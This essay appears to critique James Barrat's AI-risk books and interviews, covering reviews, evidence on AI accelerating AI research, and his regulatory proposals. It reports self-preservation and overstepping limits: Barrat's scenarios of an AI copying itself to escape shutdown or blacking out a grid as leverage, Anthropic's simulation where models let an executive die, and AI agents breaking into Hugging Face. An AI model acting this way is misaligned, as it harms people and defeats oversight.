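Publishers Weekly called the book a "bleak survey" and an "alarming horror story" that "frightens more than it convinces". It complained mainly that Barrat gives little room to other points of view. His use of Mitchell in the excerpt supports this complaint, as does his habit of moving from a worrying statistic to a worse conclusion. The audiobook's packaging describes the book as an analysis of where "both doomsayers and techno-optimists fall short", which is odd because Barrat expects humanity to lose.

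Kirkus Reviews liked it much better, calling it "gripping" and "unsettling" and recommending the notes for further reading. The reviewer pointed out that Barrat acknowledges AI's real benefits in medicine, robotics and scientific research. The review also mentions two of the book's more extreme moments: a comparison of releasing open-source code to publishing plans for a nuclear bomb, and an expert who wants rogue data centres destroyed. The expert is almost certainly Yudkowsky, who proposed this in Time magazine in 2023.

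In the San Francisco Chronicle, Kevin Canfield covered the book together with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, which came out the same month. The headline's prediction that everyone on Earth will die came from the other book. The pairing was natural, since Barrat had been popularising Yudkowsky's ideas for twelve years, but it put him beside the people he had learned from, who were now making the case to general readers themselves. Barrat's book also discusses courts, jobs and surveillance, which theirs mostly doesn't.

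### Has AI ever shown common sense?

"Common sense is not something AI has ever demonstrated," Barrat writes in his summary, just after the example about cancer. Taken literally, this was already false when he wrote it. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of questions that can't be answered from grammar alone. For example, if a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, which one is too big? By 2019 the best language models were getting about nine in ten of these right. Some of the questions could be guessed from word associations, so the scores somewhat overstated the models' common sense. But the models behind the break-ins of 2026 must have inferred a great deal that nobody had told them.

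The cancer example fails as a test of common sense, because any current chatbot can explain that a person who wants cancer gone does not want the patients dead. The remaining worry is whether a system acts on what it understands. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had enough common sense to know what people would think of the attack, but they did it anyway. Barrat's argument would be stronger if he dropped the claim about common sense and kept the one about goals.

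### AI that speeds up AI research

Barrat's other claim, that AI will help to build better AI, has held up very well. In September 2026 more than twenty researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton, warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported that they cited Anthropic's figures, according to which AI wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI did with only light supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August.

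Those numbers measure how much work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain it.

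The public part of the case rests largely on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust much of the case without seeing the evidence, though METR took no payment for the work.

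This is not yet the runaway cycle in Barrat's title, for two reasons. First, people still run the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Second, research that goes twice as fast does not necessarily keep getting faster. In a runaway cycle, each improvement in AI must speed up research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next one.

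Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used rough arithmetic to show how demanding that is. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Better models come from more training compute and from better methods. If only the methods are advancing faster, they must advance perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, so with the same computing power, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner. Cotra estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, and that this multiple has to keep growing just to hold the new pace.

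The acceleration may well keep growing, since the models keep improving. Cotra warned that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stressed that METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion too. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. A doubling without more computing power rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

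In Barrat's summary, as in Good's original argument, the machine matches or beats human beings before it starts improving itself. Events have already gone differently at Anthropic, where AI began to speed up its own development while it still needed people to direct the most important work. This gives people a chance to measure the feedback loop before AI can run it without them, which neither Good nor Barrat described.

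## Barrat as a speaker and commentator, 2013 to 2026

Barrat had interviewed experts for two decades before *Our Final Invention* led others to interview him. Danaylov released a podcast conversation with him on the day the book was published. In January 2014 Barrat went on *CBS This Morning* to discuss AI research with Gary Marcus, who had questioned the book's main premise in the New Yorker three months earlier. In a notice about the broadcast, Davidson College also invited the public to a free lecture by Barrat on 30 January. The BBC World Service interviewed him in February, and CNN did so in December, when Stephen Hawking's warning about AI was in the headlines.

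Timing helped Barrat, whose book explaining the dangers of AI was already out when Hawking and Elon Musk made the subject news in 2014. The College of New Jersey's event page, *Center Hosts “Artificial Intelligence — Promise, Peril and Ethics” on March 2, 2015*, mentions both men's warnings. Barrat's lecture that evening launched the business school's centre for innovation and ethics. He also spoke at Purdue and the University of Richmond, and to about 350 people at the Kegley Institute of Ethics in California. The praise from these hosts on the Macmillan Speakers page is advertising, but one informative remark comes from Purdue's head of information technology, who said Barrat presented "both optimistic and pessimistic visions of the future", which few people would say of him now.

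He was also reassuring in a lecture at the University of New Hampshire that probably predates ChatGPT. According to *Barrat speaks on artificial intelligence*, in the student newspaper The New Hampshire, he told a small but argumentative audience that people would be okay if they had "the willpower and foresight to tackle this". He compared AI to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which nothing can return. People would cross it without being able to see inside, but they could still debate how to manage what came next.

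He also advised the students to avoid repetitive work and train for jobs that only people can do. The newspaper listed retail, driving and legal analysis among the jobs at risk, and teaching, social work and sales among the safer ones. The rule about repetition would not have predicted what happened to programming. By 2026 Barrat was telling WXXI that humans would soon stop writing code, and that the skill to learn was working with AI agents.

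Barrat regularly uses a story about doubling to make his case. On WXXI he told a version of the old tale in which a man asks a ruler for a few grains of rice, doubled again and again, and ends up owed all the rice in the world. Barrat predicted that once a machine matched human intelligence, its intelligence would keep doubling every few days or months. His arithmetic is right, since twenty doublings multiply a quantity by about a million. At one doubling a month, a machine would go from human level to "a million times more intelligent than we are", as Barrat put it, in less than two years. But he assumes that intelligence doubles, and nobody has a unit for measuring when one mind is twice as intelligent as another. Barrat also mentioned the riddle about lilies that double until they cover a pond, which helps his case less because the lilies stop doubling when the pond is full.

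When his first book was new, Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that he was thinking about a film version. The closest thing to one is *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), a documentary by Chris Paine, who interviewed him for it. Kurzweil, Musk and Jerry Kaplan also appear, and Musk paid for a weekend of free streaming.

Barrat still speaks and gives interviews. In November 2025 he joined a session on AI and the fate of humanity at the Texas Book Festival. In March 2026 he was a guest on the Machine Ethics podcast. *Intelligence explosion with James Barrat* (Byford and Barrat, 2026), the notes for that episode, describes the two men as "trying to stay positive" about extinction, regulation and the super-rich. In May, WXXI announced that he was working on his next book, but he did not describe it on air, and the new book he held up for the camera was *The Intelligence Explosion*.

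### From Asilomar to "unplug it"

In the *Smithsonian* interview, Barrat called for "an Asilomar Conference for A.I.", referring to a 1975 meeting of biologists in California. The biologists had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some feared that they might create a dangerous microbe. They postponed the riskiest experiments until they had met at Asilomar and agreed on precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health then made similar rules a condition of its grants. Barrat credited the guidelines with making genetically modified crops and promising gene therapies possible without any known accident.

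The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, held an Asilomar conference for AI researchers in 2017, and the participants agreed on 23 principles. But they had not paused their research first, and no funder enforced the principles afterwards. Barrat had anticipated the difficulty, telling *Smithsonian* that Google and IBM would not want to share their secrets and that the Defense Department would not want to open its laboratories to China. The biologists of 1975 had much less money at stake, and many of them depended on the same government funder.

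His other model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors, under agreements with governments, to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. At first he wanted a looser version, a partnership in which governments and companies would share ideas about security. By 2026 he wanted inspectors who could enter sites and withhold approval, and he wanted all AI development to stop until they existed. He mistakenly told WXXI that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without the IAEA's approval; national regulators license the plants. His proposal therefore needs both a licensing authority, like the one for aircraft that he also mentioned, and an international inspectorate.

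The inspectorate would be harder to set up. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but anyone who has a trained AI model can copy it. AI inspectors would probably have to track the specialised chips and large data centres that companies need to train the most powerful models.

When Evan Dawson, the host of the WXXI programme, asked whether the first step was to "just unplug it", Barrat said yes. He said that if he were king, he would take AI away from children, sensitive infrastructure and the internet, then fund a "Los Alamos project" for safe AI, named after the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In the *Smithsonian* interview he had called MIRI's work on "friendly" AI encouraging. On WXXI he said that the institute had worked on safety for 20 years and had got nowhere.

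Barrat was asking for an effort on the scale of Los Alamos, but money alone wouldn't recreate the conditions there. The laboratory's physicists knew what would count as success and could test a bomb in the desert. There is no agreed test for whether a superintelligence is safe, and a failed trial might leave no chance for another. Some safety research also requires running powerful models, so his proposed shutdown would need an exception for it.

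He explained his change of tone in the same interview. "I used to try to be measured about this," he said, but he gave up because nobody with the power to change course was doing much. His stated reason was political rather than based on new evidence that the danger had grown, though he also cited evidence, including experiments on AI behaviour.

### Would an AI cut off its own power?

When a WXXI listener complained that guests never explain how AI would destroy civilisation, Barrat offered several possibilities. A machine could manipulate people psychologically, or copy itself to so many data centres that nobody could switch it off. It might invent microscopic robots that turned everything, including people, into computing hardware. His most down-to-earth example was a machine that took down the American electricity grid in pursuit of resources.

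Another listener asked why an AI that resists shutdown would cut the power. Barrat replied that it would wait until it had another source, or would black out the eastern seaboard while it "lived in California". This mostly answers the objection, because the eastern and western grids are connected by only a few limited links, so one can fail without the other, and a machine able to cause such a failure could hold people to ransom. But a blackout doesn't give anyone more electricity, so the reply changes the machine's motive from acquiring resources to threatening or attacking people. Barrat also said that a machine a thousand times more intelligent than people would find its own energy supply because "it just will", which won't persuade anyone who doubts him.

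A caller then asked whether an AI that used up the Earth's resources would also destroy itself. Barrat said it would have the foresight not to chop down the tree it was standing on. He had given a better answer earlier in the hour, when he said AI doesn't need a clean environment and could even run in space. It could therefore ruin things people need without harming itself.

In explaining the blackout, Barrat claimed that Congress had estimated that only one American in ten would be alive a year after losing the grid. The figure comes from the novel *One Second After*, which Representative Roscoe Bartlett had read before publication and described at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on 10 July 2008. In it, a nuclear weapon explodes high above the United States and produces an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) that wrecks the country's infrastructure, and 90 per cent of the population dies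 within a year. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, the chairman of a commission Congress had created to study the threat, said it was "in the correct range". He added that there was no experience of such a loss, and reasoned that a basically rural economy could support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population.

Others repeated the number with less explanation. In a later statement to Congress, Peter Pry, who had worked with the commission, warned that a long blackout could kill "up to 9 of 10 Americans". Power Magazine reported that James Woolsey, a former CIA director, gave a Senate committee two estimates, two-thirds and 90 per cent. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes a speaker named Wood, who put the commission's estimate in the tens of millions, "perhaps a great deal more". A review of the evidence, *An assessment of threats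 to the American power grid* (2019), found no published model behind the 90 per cent figure and could not trace it to a primary source.

The figure also applies to a different disaster from Barrat's. The pulse in the novel ruins equipment across the country, while an attack over the internet might only switch it off. Graham told the same hearing that protective circuits had prevented damage in the north-eastern blackout of 2003, and that power was back within two days. To keep the country dark for a year, an AI would have to destroy many large transformers, which can take one to three years to replace.

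### Salesmen, rival states and book sales

A commenter on YouTube objected that AI is not sentient, that people are building the data centres, and that the heads of AI companies are "snake oil salesmen". Barrat rightly replied that a machine that can solve problems in many settings may be dangerous whether or not it feels anything. His reply about data centres was weaker. He predicted that they would soon build themselves, and recalled factories in Russia where the products signalled which parts they needed, which is ordinary automation. He never answered the charge about salesmen, even when Dawson raised it again.

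That charge needed an answer because the conversation relied on statements by company heads, which are weak evidence if they exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Dawson said that Sam Altman of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 2 per cent and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at about 25 per cent. Barrat agreed that nobody would board an aeroplane with such odds of crashing. He could have pointed out that Yudkowsky and Omohundro gave similar warnings long before companies were selling chatbots.

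Some better evidence came in July, when Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. People promoting a product don't usually ask the government for a way to hold it back. Still, they were asking for the ability to slow down later, which requires their companies to give up little now.

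Experiments answer the commenter better than executives' estimates do, but Barrat misdescribed his most striking example. He said that an AI had arranged its maker's death because the man planned to unplug it. He seems to have meant a simulation run by Anthropic in which AI models had an opportunity to let a fictional company executive die, and some took it. The executive was not the AI's maker, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic itself called the set-up "extremely contrived". Barrat did say that AI had done this only "in a toy way", but he then called such stories "real", and a listener could easily have concluded that someone had nearly died.

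The result is still worrying. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, which covers the wider set of tests, reports that Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. This makes the behaviour harder to dismiss as play-acting. When Anthropic published the work in 2025, it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

The last objection came from a listener who argued that China and Russia would carry on if the United States stopped, and that intelligence services would do so even if every country signed a treaty. He thought the best defence was a powerful AI on one's own side. Barrat hoped that China also wanted to survive, and predicted that fear would eventually bring the two countries together. He took the idea of cooperating instead of competing from Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk.

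A shared interest in survival is a good reason to sign a treaty, but it doesn't stop anyone from cheating. Barrat had already proposed international inspections, which would partly address this problem, but he did not mention them here. He also did not make the reply that follows most directly from his books, that building a superintelligence first does not ensure that it serves your interests if nobody can control it. He said that China's AI was not that great, and that for a long time its developers had just put "shells" over American models. This was out of date by 2026, when Chinese companies such as DeepSeek were training capable models of their own. China's progress matters to the argument because a pause is much riskier for a country whose rival is close behind.

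The same listener accused Barrat of "shilling for book sales" with science fiction. Barrat held up the new book and replied good-humouredly that anyone who wanted to be rich would not write non-fiction. That is probably true, but his books also bring him lectures, which help sell more copies. At New Hampshire, the audience bought nearly every copy on offer. Still, his motives have no bearing on whether he is right. The complaint about science fiction was the stronger half of the objection, and he ran out of time before answering it. Earlier in the programme he had admitted that some of his scenarios sounded "science fiction ish", but insisted that they were practical.

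### The "chastening accident"

Barrat told WXXI that perhaps only a "chastening accident" would change policy. He took the phrase from Wendell Wallach, a Yale ethicist, who used it about automation to mean a failure bad enough to teach people a lesson but not to ruin them. Barrat doubted that AI would cause one, because he expected its failures to be "terminal".

He supported his view with the sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, which argues that serious accidents are unavoidable in complex systems with tightly interdependent parts. But Perrow's theory fits Wallach's hope at least as well as Barrat's fear. One of its main examples, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, caused no immediate deaths and led American regulators to tighten their rules on operator training and emergency planning.

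Two months after the WXXI interview, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack was serious but not terminal, which showed that AI can produce the kind of accident Barrat thought unlikely. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared the same month, but its signatories could only ask for new tools, and the government would decide whether to build them.
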